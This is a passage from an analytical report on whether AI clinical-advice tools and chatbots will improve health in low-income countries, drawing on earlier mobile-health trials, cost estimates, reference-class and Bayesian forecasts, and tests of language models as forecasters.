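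Mukherjee, Sarker and Khanduja (2026), who work for the consultancy MSC, write that very few AI health projects in poorer countries have moved beyond the pilot stage. They blame poor connectivity, staff with little digital experience, fragmented data and short donor grants. *From pilot to policy* (2026) gives much the same reasons and reports that hospitals in Kenya and Rwanda struggled to pay for tuberculosis-screening software once donor funding ended.

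This evidence is thin. Neither article counts the pilots, and MSC promotes its own alternative, small models that run without the internet. The charities' AI tools are probably also very new, so the figure of one in 28 reflects how new the field is more than how often its tools fail. The older record is stronger evidence for the sceptics, but whether it applies to AI depends on which steps AI changes between a tool and a patient's recovery.

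### Reading the notes, whatever the illness

Older decision-support tools required nurses to fill in a form on the screen, often after they had written the same details on paper. A language model can read the notes they are already typing. This raises uptake, as Penda found when it changed AI Consult from a tool that staff opened with a button to one that checked their notes in the background.

But the gain depends on typed notes, and a clinic that keeps paper records has none for the model to read. OpenAI suggests a tool that staff could speak to, which would help if it worked in their language. According to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), more than 90% of the data used to train early language models came from English-language sources.

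Poor internet access is a bigger obstacle for a language model than it was for the older tools. The tablets in Burkina Faso had to send their records only about once a week, but a model on a distant server needs a connection for every answer. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the tuberculosis software that stayed in large-scale use the longest ran on laptops without internet access, in places including Pakistan and Bangladesh. Small language models might also be able to give written advice offline, though of somewhat lower quality.

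A tool that covers every condition should be easier to maintain. The Malawian project removed its app for sick children when its funding ended, partly because the advice might go out of date. When a guideline changes, a clinician could rewrite a paragraph of a language model's instructions instead of waiting for a programmer to change the rules and reinstall the software. Someone still has to make the change and check the results, but a health ministry can find a clinician more easily than a programmer.

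*From pilot to policy* argues the opposite, that AI is harder to sustain than earlier digital tools because it needs large datasets, constant updating and clear rules on liability. Liability is a problem for any AI, but the need for data applies mainly to systems that a health service trains itself. The company that makes a general model does most of the work of collecting data and updating, and the ministry's main worry is that a new version may behave differently from the one it tested.

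General tools have not yet improved care more than narrow ones, and AI Consult changed antibiotic prescribing far less than the narrower ePOCT+ did. A general tool may be more useful in rare, serious cases that no rule covers, but only a very large trial could show this.

### A few cents a patient

The language model at Penda cost about 4 cents per patient. The TIMCI project's oximeter and decision-support tool cost a small Tanzanian clinic about $583 a year, including $267 to run the software. Such a clinic sees about 42 sick children a week, or 2,200 a year, so a model at Penda's price would cost it about $87 a year. If that replaced the whole cost of running the software, the clinic's yearly bill would fall to about $400. Most of the other costs are for training and equipment, which a cheaper model would not reduce.

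Technology companies often donate computing, which is already cheap. *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an Amazon programme that will give computing credits and AI tools to health charities, government agencies and researchers, with Kenyan providers among the participants. This helps teams that are building a product, but earlier services mostly closed because they had no one to repair, update and supervise them, and computing credits do not pay for that work.

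### A model two years out of date

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of it. By July 2025, OpenAI had already reported that a later model, o3, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of answers to health questions. A trial takes a year or more to run and publish, so the evidence will always concern an old model. Fairless makes this point about AI evaluations in general.

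It would be wrong to dismiss the results for that reason, because some of them depend much more on the model than others.

| Result with an older model | Would a better model change it? |
|---|---|
| In Kano, 35% of suggestions led away from the physician's plan | Probably a lot |
| Reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits they checked at Penda | Probably a lot, though some errors came from local shorthand and incomplete notes |
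| Doctors rated 92% of red alerts safe and appropriate | A little, because there is little left to gain |
| Officers fully followed 19.5% of red alerts | Perhaps, if they came to trust the tool more |
| 76% of patients with fever got antibiotics | Probably not much without coaching |
| Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients | Probably not much, because most patients recover anyway |

The usefulness of the red alerts depended heavily on whether officers followed them. Assuming officers followed good and poor alerts equally often, about 18% of red alerts contained good advice that the officer followed in full. Perfect advice would have raised that to 19.5%. If officers had followed twice as many alerts, with GPT-4o's advice unchanged, it would have been about 36%.

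A better model would also catch more of the problems that GPT-4o missed, a benefit this calculation leaves out. It might be more persuasive, because it would raise fewer trivial points and explain the serious ones better. The health workers in Kano could hardly tell good suggestions from bad, so a model that made one suggestion and was nearly always right would make their job much easier. That is probably where the newest models would improve most on the published results.

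It would still be hard to show that patients did better. If Penda repeated the trial at the same size with a model from late 2026, the trial would probably not detect even a 25% drop in treatment failures.

### Patients who ask for themselves

Pilots that closed when their grants ended are the least useful evidence about AI that patients use on their own. A mother with a smartphone can describe her child's cough to a general chatbot without anyone first signing a contract with the health ministry. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), which announces a programme for African clinics, states that many people already use AI to help them navigate their own care, but gives no figures.

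A product that earns its money elsewhere does not need a health grant to survive. M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, may be a better comparison for such products than a health pilot. Fairless writes that it began with £1 million each from the British government's aid department and the phone company Vodafone, and that it built on Kenyans' existing practice of trading phone credit. Mobile money is now common worldwide. But a company can also withdraw a service for reasons unrelated to the country, as happened in Rwanda when Babylon collapsed.

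Direct use could also help people whom the clinic trials could not include. TIMCI enrolled children whose parents had already brought them to a clinic, so a trial like it would not show the benefit if a chatbot persuaded more parents to come on the first day a child was in danger. Nobody has yet shown such an effect in these countries, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the clinic trials as an upper limit on AI's benefits.

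Giving people direct access to chatbots has its own drawbacks. Only about one in four of the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone, according to Fairless, and fewer women than men are online. People using a chatbot on their own also have no nurse to catch a mistake. Where they can buy antibiotics freely, as in Cambodia, a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong purchase.

PROMPTS, a service run by Jacaranda Health, avoids the smartphone problem by using ordinary text messages. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports that it had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by 20 November 2026. PROMPTS uses AI to help answer mothers' questions, whereas India's Kilkari plays recordings. Its staff track how long enrolment takes, how many mothers consent, how many messages arrive and how many questions the helpdesk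 resolves. Staff caught problems in Ghana this way, and the monitoring should also reveal losses like those that Kilkari suffered from changed SIM cards.

PROMPTS looks more like a mobile health service with AI added than an exception to the old pattern. Jacaranda spent ten years building it, and mothers consent in person as well as by text, so the service still depends on somebody to sign them up. Jacaranda says randomised trials have tested its impact. The 4.4 million figure measures reach, and Kilkari and South Africa's MomConnect also reached millions without good evidence of large health gains.

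### Acting in place of a clinician

Advice has no effect if the person who gets it ignores it. An AI system that made the decision itself would not depend on someone following its advice, and it could work where there is no clinician to advise. Of all the claimed differences, this one would do most to break the comparison, but it has the least evidence.

Software that reads chest X-rays is the closest precedent, but its score leads to only one follow-up, a sputum test, while general care involves examining the patient and choosing among many actions. A newer model would reason better from a health worker's notes than the one in Kano did, but someone would still have to listen to the child's chest.

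The shortage of staff strengthens the argument for substitution less than it seems. OpenAI puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers, but part of that gap is a lack of money for salaries. A good AI system could let a ministry hire cheaper staff and have them do more. That would be a real gain, but the ministry would have to find the salaries, change the rules on who may prescribe, and decide who is responsible when the AI is wrong. *From pilot to policy* describes the question of responsibility as unresolved in many countries.

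Current programmes still rely on health workers. According to Medical Device Network, Gates has stressed that the Horizon 1000 tools will support health workers, not replace them. OpenAI suggested that a later version of AI Consult could be an agent that changes the patient's record after a clinician confirms the change. As long as a clinician has to approve each action, the old problem of staff ignoring advice remains.

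### Drugs, beds and money

Michigan Public reports that a Penda officer heard a baby's heart murmur after an alert. A specialist gave the baby medicines, and the baby may also need surgery. All of this care is available in Nairobi, but most of the families whom Tanzanian staff referred in the TIMCI trial never reached a hospital.

Faster information can sometimes lead more patients to attend a referral, as it seems to have done in the Rwandan eye-screening trial. An AI system might also phone families after a referral, answer their questions and find out who had not gone. But it would not cover the cost of travel, and even free transport was not enough in Uganda.

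AI might also improve the supply of drugs. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda, who often has to judge how ill a child is without immediate access to tests, doctors or medicines. He imagines a phone that would help her recognise a dangerous pattern, know when to refer, and anticipate which medicines her patients will need before they run out. Uganda's mTrac also aimed to prevent shortages, but the supply chain could not always respond to the ones that people reported. Better forecasts help when the medicine is in the wrong warehouse, but not when nobody has bought it.

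Money for medicines and staff is now scarcer. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the US government shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut (Bishop 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The mobile health trials mostly took place when foreign aid was more generous, so if clinics now have fewer drugs and staff, the old results could even overstate the benefits of AI.

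Mobile health trials are therefore still a good basis for predicting how AI tools that advise clinic staff will affect patients' health, though uptake and maintenance will probably be better than the trials suggest. The trials are a weaker guide to what patients will do with chatbots, and no guide to new vaccines and drugs.

### The programmes that will test it

The largest test in clinics is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed up to $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that Rwanda is first, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. Rwanda also wants decision-support tools for its 60,000 or more community health workers. *Gates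 and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) quotes the goal of making care much better and, "if possible, twice as efficient". The efficiency target is bold, because AI Consult did not shorten the median visit in the Kenyan trial.

Progress toward the 1,000 clinics is hard to judge. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a July newspaper article, still describes them as a plan that starts with a pilot in Rwanda, and gives no number of clinics reached. It also lists a separate Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, for which the foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years.

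The budget comes to about $50,000 per clinic, although some of it is technology rather than cash. That is close to the $59,000 per facility that Papua New Guinea's project spent on solar-powered oxygen, oximeters and training, after which pneumonia deaths fell by more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI programme, since those facilities had wards and most clinics do not, but it shows what else the money might do. The model would use little of the budget. If each of the 1,000 clinics saw 5,000 patients a year, a model that cost 4 cents per patient, as Penda's did, would take $200,000 a year in total. The rest could pay for coaching, repairs and connections, which many earlier projects could not afford for long.

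Horizon 1000 could also answer the question that the Kenyan trial left open. Its 1,000 clinics, if they were of that size, would see five million patients a year, far more than the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen of PATH thought necessary. The programme cannot equip every clinic at once, so it could randomise the order in which they get the tools, as the researchers in Burkina Faso did with districts. OpenAI has promised to learn openly and to measure success by what improves care, but its announcement does not mention a comparison group. Without one, it might remain unclear whether patients had benefited, even if the programme reached all 1,000 clinics.

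Other funding is also arriving faster than evidence. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 40% of it for health care, including drug and vaccine discovery and tools for health workers. Two months later its Africa head, Dr Basinga, warned in Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026) that AI should not become an automatic response to every problem. The foundation may well extend the funding, and Suzman expects the total to grow. But two years is much less than the five that Garrett Mehl of WHO thought Tanzania's immunisation register would need just to settle in.

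## How can the record be turned into a numerical forecast?

A health ministry deciding whether to buy an AI advice tool needs an estimate of how many patients the tool will help. Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar past cases before considering what is special about the new one.

### Starting from past cases

The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts Kahneman's experience with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and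 schools rarely used the curriculum.

The members had taken an "inside view", based on their own plans and abilities. The expert's second answer was an "outside view", based on what had happened to other teams. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps for taking the outside view:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough to give meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new project.
2. Find out how widely the results of those projects varied.
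3. Compare the new project with that spread to find its most likely result.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used past cost overruns to forecast the costs of new projects for Britain's transport ministry. Among 172 finished road projects, half had overrun their budgets by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who estimates a cost of £100 million and accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than their predecessors did.

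Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it is harder to choose a reference class for an unfamiliar technology, such as AI. The method also does little good when promoters exaggerate on purpose to win money, because they do not want a more accurate forecast. Companies and charities competing for AI grants may be tempted to do the same.

For a tool like AI Consult, one possible reference class is large randomised trials of tools that advised health workers on a broad range of patients and then measured the patients' health. At least four trials fit. With ePOCT+ in Tanzania, 3.7% of children had a clinical failure, compared with 3.8% without it. The odds ratio for adverse pregnancy outcomes was 0.99 with the antenatal register in Palestine and 1.17 in the CLIP trials on pre-eclampsia. In TIMCI, severe complications were slightly more common with oximeters and a decision-support tool. The middle result in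 this class is no benefit or a very slight worsening.

The second class, programmes for people with heart disease, stroke or high blood pressure, looks much better. A trial in India found an odds ratio of 0.58 for new cardiovascular events, and death rates among Chinese stroke patients were 27% lower over almost six years, but mWellcare had no measurable benefit. Most of AI Consult's patients had infections, so the first class is a closer match for it. A ministry that planned to use a language model mainly for regular check-ups of stroke patients could reasonably start its forecast from the second.

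The third step adjusts for known differences, using Flyvbjerg's rule about evidence. There is good evidence that staff use a tool more when it reads the notes automatically than when they have to open it, which justifies a small upward adjustment. Newer models plausibly give better advice, but nobody has yet shown that the better advice makes patients healthier, so this justifies a smaller adjustment.

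### A forecast of 150,000 lives

A mathematical model published in 2015 predicted that pulse oximeters could prevent about 148,000 child deaths from pneumonia a year in 15 countries (range 112,000 to 193,000) if hospitals had oxygen. The model relied on data from hospitals with improved oxygen supplies, but the TIMCI trial by Beynon and colleagues, run in ordinary clinics, found no such benefit.

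The table compares the model's main assumptions about care with what happened in the trial to children aged two months to five years.

| Step | Model | TIMCI, oximeter alone | TIMCI, oximeter and decision tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oximeter available (model) or used on eligible children (trial) | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Children with a severe result who reach a hospital | 52% | 5% | 10% |
| Hospital treatment | Cures 92.5% | Oxygen recorded for 1 of 30 referred children | Oxygen recorded for 0 of 46 |

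The 52% is the product of two assumptions, that staff and families would act on 85% of severe results and that 61% of families could reach a hospital in time. The 61% came from a study of severe pneumonia in Tanzania, but only about one in five families referred by the TIMCI clinics there went to a hospital.

If deaths prevented fell in proportion to the share of children reaching hospital, the estimate would drop from 148,000 to between 15,000 and 28,000. This correction is crude because some children who stay at home recover with antibiotics, and the 15 countries did not include Tanzania. A good project could also meet the original assumption. Beynon and colleagues cite a study in Ethiopia in which staff with oximeters referred 78% of children with severe pneumonia and 53% of those families completed the referral, so about 41% reached hospital.

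The model was partly right. The modellers found that oximeters would prevent no more deaths than the IMCI guideline alone unless oxygen was available in at least 60% of cases, and deaths fell by more than half in the Papua New Guinea project, which put oxygen in the same building as the child. The mistake was to treat a forecast for places with oxygen as a forecast for ordinary clinics. The stated range did not reflect this error because the modellers varied hospital access by only about 10% either way.

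### Multiplying the links

A chain forecast makes such assumptions visible by giving each step between the tool and the patient its own number. For an AI tool that advises clinic staff, the number of treatment failures prevented in every 1,000 visits is:

failures per 1,000 visits × share that better advice could prevent × uptake × share of advice that is correct × adherence to advice × follow-through

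Follow-through is the share of cases in which the patient gets the recommended care and that care works. The table gives a best guess for each link and shows how the forecast changes when that link alone takes a lower or higher value.

| Link | Best guess | Basis | Values tried | Failures prevented per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 visits | 20 | AI Consult trial, usual care | 10 to 38 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
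| Share that better advice could prevent | 30% | Assumption | 10% to 60% | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Uptake | 75% | Decision tool in TIMCI, Tanzania | 22% to 100% | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Advice correct | 92% | Red alerts, AI Consult trial | 49% to 100% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Adherence to advice | 48% | Red alerts, AI Consult trial | 20% to 77% | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Follow-through | 70% | Assumption | 20% to 100% | 0.4 to 2.0 |

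Multiplying the best guesses gives 1.4 failures prevented per 1,000 visits, or 7% of all failures. At 4 cents a visit, the language model would cost about $29 for each failure prevented, not counting devices, coaching and repairs.

Several values come from Agweyu and colleagues. For correct advice, the lowest value counts only the red alerts that their reviewers rated definitely safe and appropriate, and the best guess adds those rated mostly safe and appropriate. For adherence, the best guess counts a partly followed alert as half, while the lowest value leaves such alerts out and the highest counts them in full. The lowest uptake is from the first version of AI Consult, which officers had to open themselves, and the highest is for a tool that always runs. The 38 failures per 1,000 visits come from the usual-care clinics in the ePOCT+ trial, which defined failure differently. The lowest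 follow-through is the share of referred families in Tanzania who went to hospital.

No single change raises the answer above 3. The share of failures that better advice could prevent has the largest effect on the answer and the least evidence behind it. Reviewers could estimate this share by reading the records of patients whose treatment failed and judging whether a different decision would have helped.

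The chain also shows that the AI Consult trial's target of halving failures was unrealistic. Even if better advice could have prevented every failure and every patient had got the recommended care, failures could have fallen by at most 44%, because officers would have fully followed correct advice for only that share of patients (92% × 48%). If partial adherence were as good as full adherence, the maximum would be about 70%, and halving failures would still have required nearly everything else to go right.

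This calculation has several weaknesses. The adherence figures are for red alerts, and officers may respond differently to milder ones. The 92% applies only to problems the model noticed, because nobody counted the ones it missed. The links in the chain may not be independent, and if staff follow good advice more readily than bad, the true benefit is larger. Most importantly, the calculation multiplies positive numbers and leaves out failures caused by wrong advice, so it can never predict net harm. The Kenyan estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients had a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, which includes a small net harm.

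### Models that differ a thousandfold

Taking the lowest value for every link in the table gives 0.004 failures prevented per 1,000 visits, and taking the highest gives 17.5. The links are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values at once, but the roughly 4,000-fold gap shows how much the forecast depends on the values chosen.

Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health. Landscape review to identify promising areas for impact*, which the funder Coefficient Giving commissioned in late 2025, used rough models of the same general kind. The researchers listed 258 organisations that apply AI to health and modelled the cost-effectiveness of a selection. The best looked over a thousand times as cost-effective as the worst. Some of that gap is real, because a tool used where many people die of treatable diseases can do far more good than one used in a rich country. But the researchers warn that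 small changes in the assumptions could shift the results a good deal, and they did not publish the estimates for individual organisations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is real.

The general findings are more useful than the range. In the models, most of the value of diagnostic and decision-support tools often came from treating more patients rather than from greater accuracy. This fits tuberculosis screening, where reaching people who were out when the team visited would find far more cases than perfect software. Rethink Priorities gave a low rating to tools meant to change patients' behaviour, because the effects were modest and faded while the cost per user was fairly high. The Kenyan trials of text messages support that rating.

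Rethink Priorities' more hopeful rating for decision support, "medium to high", depends partly on better referrals preventing deaths in poorer countries. The failed referrals in TIMCI are a reason to doubt that they would, though Rethink Priorities lists referral follow-through among its main uncertainties.

The organisations using the newest AI rarely had good evidence of results, so the modellers sometimes based their assumptions on organisations with older technology and better data. This amounts to reference-class forecasting. One newer tool they profile, HEP Assist, helps call-centre staff advise community health workers in Ethiopia on sick children. It entered a pilot in ten call centres in 2024, and Rethink Priorities found no published results on accuracy, referrals or health.

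### Combining past trials with the Kenyan result

A Bayesian update combines a forecaster's belief before a trial, called the prior, with the trial's result, weighting each by its precision. The result of a large trial therefore largely replaces a vague prior, while a small trial does little to change a well-founded one.

Suppose a sceptic starts from the class of trials that found almost no effect, then adjusts slightly for the higher uptake of AI. She centres her prior on an odds ratio of 0.95. The calculation uses logarithms, because a halving and a doubling of the odds are then equally far from no effect. On the log scale, her prior has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so she is about 95% sure that the true odds ratio lies between 0.71 and 1.28.

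1. The Kenyan odds ratio of 0.77 becomes −0.26. Its interval, 0.55 to 1.08, runs from −0.60 to 0.08 on the log scale. Dividing that width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.17.
2. The weight of each is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation or error. The prior gets 1 ÷ 0.15² = 44.4, and the trial gets 1 ÷ 0.17² = 34.6.
3. The weighted average is (44.4 × −0.05 + 34.6 × −0.26) ÷ 79.0 = −0.14, which is an odds ratio of 0.87.
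4. The new standard deviation is 1 ÷ √79.0 = 0.11, which gives a 95% range of 0.70 to 1.08.

The sceptic should now think there is about a 90% chance that the tool reduces failures at all, but only about a 24% chance that it cuts the odds of failure by a fifth or more.

People who start with different beliefs reach different answers from the same trial. The hopeful prior in the table is centred on 0.75, roughly the middle of the results for heart disease, stroke and high blood pressure.

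| Prior | Centre (standard deviation) | Odds ratio after the Kenyan trial (95% range) | Fewer failures per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trial alone | – | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | 4.5 |
| Hopeful | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.76 (0.61 to 0.95) | 4.7 |
| Sceptical | 0.95 (0.15) | 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08) | 2.6 |
| Firmly sceptical | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.03) | 1.3 |

The optimist can conclude that the tool works because her range excludes the possibility of no effect, but the sceptic can't. However, the optimist's conclusion comes mostly from a doubtful choice of reference class, because the trials she relies on had quite different patients.

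The choice between the trial's adjusted and unadjusted figures affects the forecast at least as much as the choice of prior. With the unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08, the sceptical prior gives a forecast of 1.02, with a range of 0.83 to 1.25, which leaves almost no expected benefit. The adjusted figure is better, but the forecast depends so much on the statistical adjustment that its range understates the uncertainty.

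These answers describe the average effect in Penda's clinics with GPT-4o, and a forecast for another clinic needs a wider range. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect varied between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log scale, although the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.67. Adding 0.22 to the sceptic's uncertainty widens her range to 0.53–1.41 for the next clinic of the same kind. For a national service, she should also move the centre of her range closer to 1, because effects usually shrink as programmes grow.

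### Asking experts and language models

A forecaster could also ask experts what they expect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, of which 66 had results. The forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. The more confident forecasters were less accurate.

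Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, is more pessimistic. In five studies, 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. The two findings are compatible because Bowen found that the predictions were noisy as well as too optimistic, and averaging many forecasts removes much of the noise. Averaging does not remove the optimism, so a ministry that asks a panel of experts should average their answers and then lower the result.

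Sample-size calculations are another record of what researchers hoped for. They give the effect a trial is designed to detect. Researchers do not always expect that effect, but few would run a trial to detect one they thought impossible.

| Trial | Effect the researchers planned to detect | Effect they found |
|---|---|---|
| TIMCI, India and Tanzania | Severe complications down 30% | Slightly up |
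| CLIP, three countries | Deaths and serious illness down 20% | Odds 17% higher, could be chance |
| Kilkari, India | Exclusive breastfeeding up 5 points | Up 0.4 points, could be chance |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Treatment failures down 50% | Odds 23% lower, could be chance |
| Solar-powered oxygen, Papua New Guinea | Pneumonia deaths down 25% | Down 59%, not randomised |

The results fell short in all four randomised trials. Only the oxygen project beat its target.

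Language models may prove better forecasters than experts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. She measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave an error of 0.082.

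Vivalt also tried the outside view on an older collection of development programmes, predicting each study's result from other studies of the same kind of programme. The median error was 0.093. The two sets of studies differ, so this is not a fair comparison with the language models, but it does suggest that a language model can use details that a simple average ignores. About 80% of the actual results fell inside the models' 80% ranges, and longer study plans led to better forecasts.

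An error of 0.053 standard deviations is small for most outcomes in economics, but not for rare ones. If 2% of patients have a treatment failure, the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so an error of that size is about 7 failures per 1,000 patients. That is more than the benefit the Kenyan trial estimated. The models would probably make smaller errors on an outcome this rare, but a forecast of no effect would also look very accurate.

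Other tests are less encouraging. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested predictions for 7,207 registered trials. The language models showed only modest skill, and their 90% prediction ranges contained only 58–70% of the results. This overconfidence is dangerous if anyone uses a model's forecast to justify a smaller trial.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports a test of language models on two field experiments, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, that had raised COVID-19 vaccination using methods from information to cash payments. The models did not reproduce how the interventions changed people's behaviour, even after the researchers trained some of them on a pilot of the same trial. Forecasting whether a nurse will act on an alert is a similar problem, so for now a language model's forecast deserves no more weight than that of a sensible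 panel of experts.
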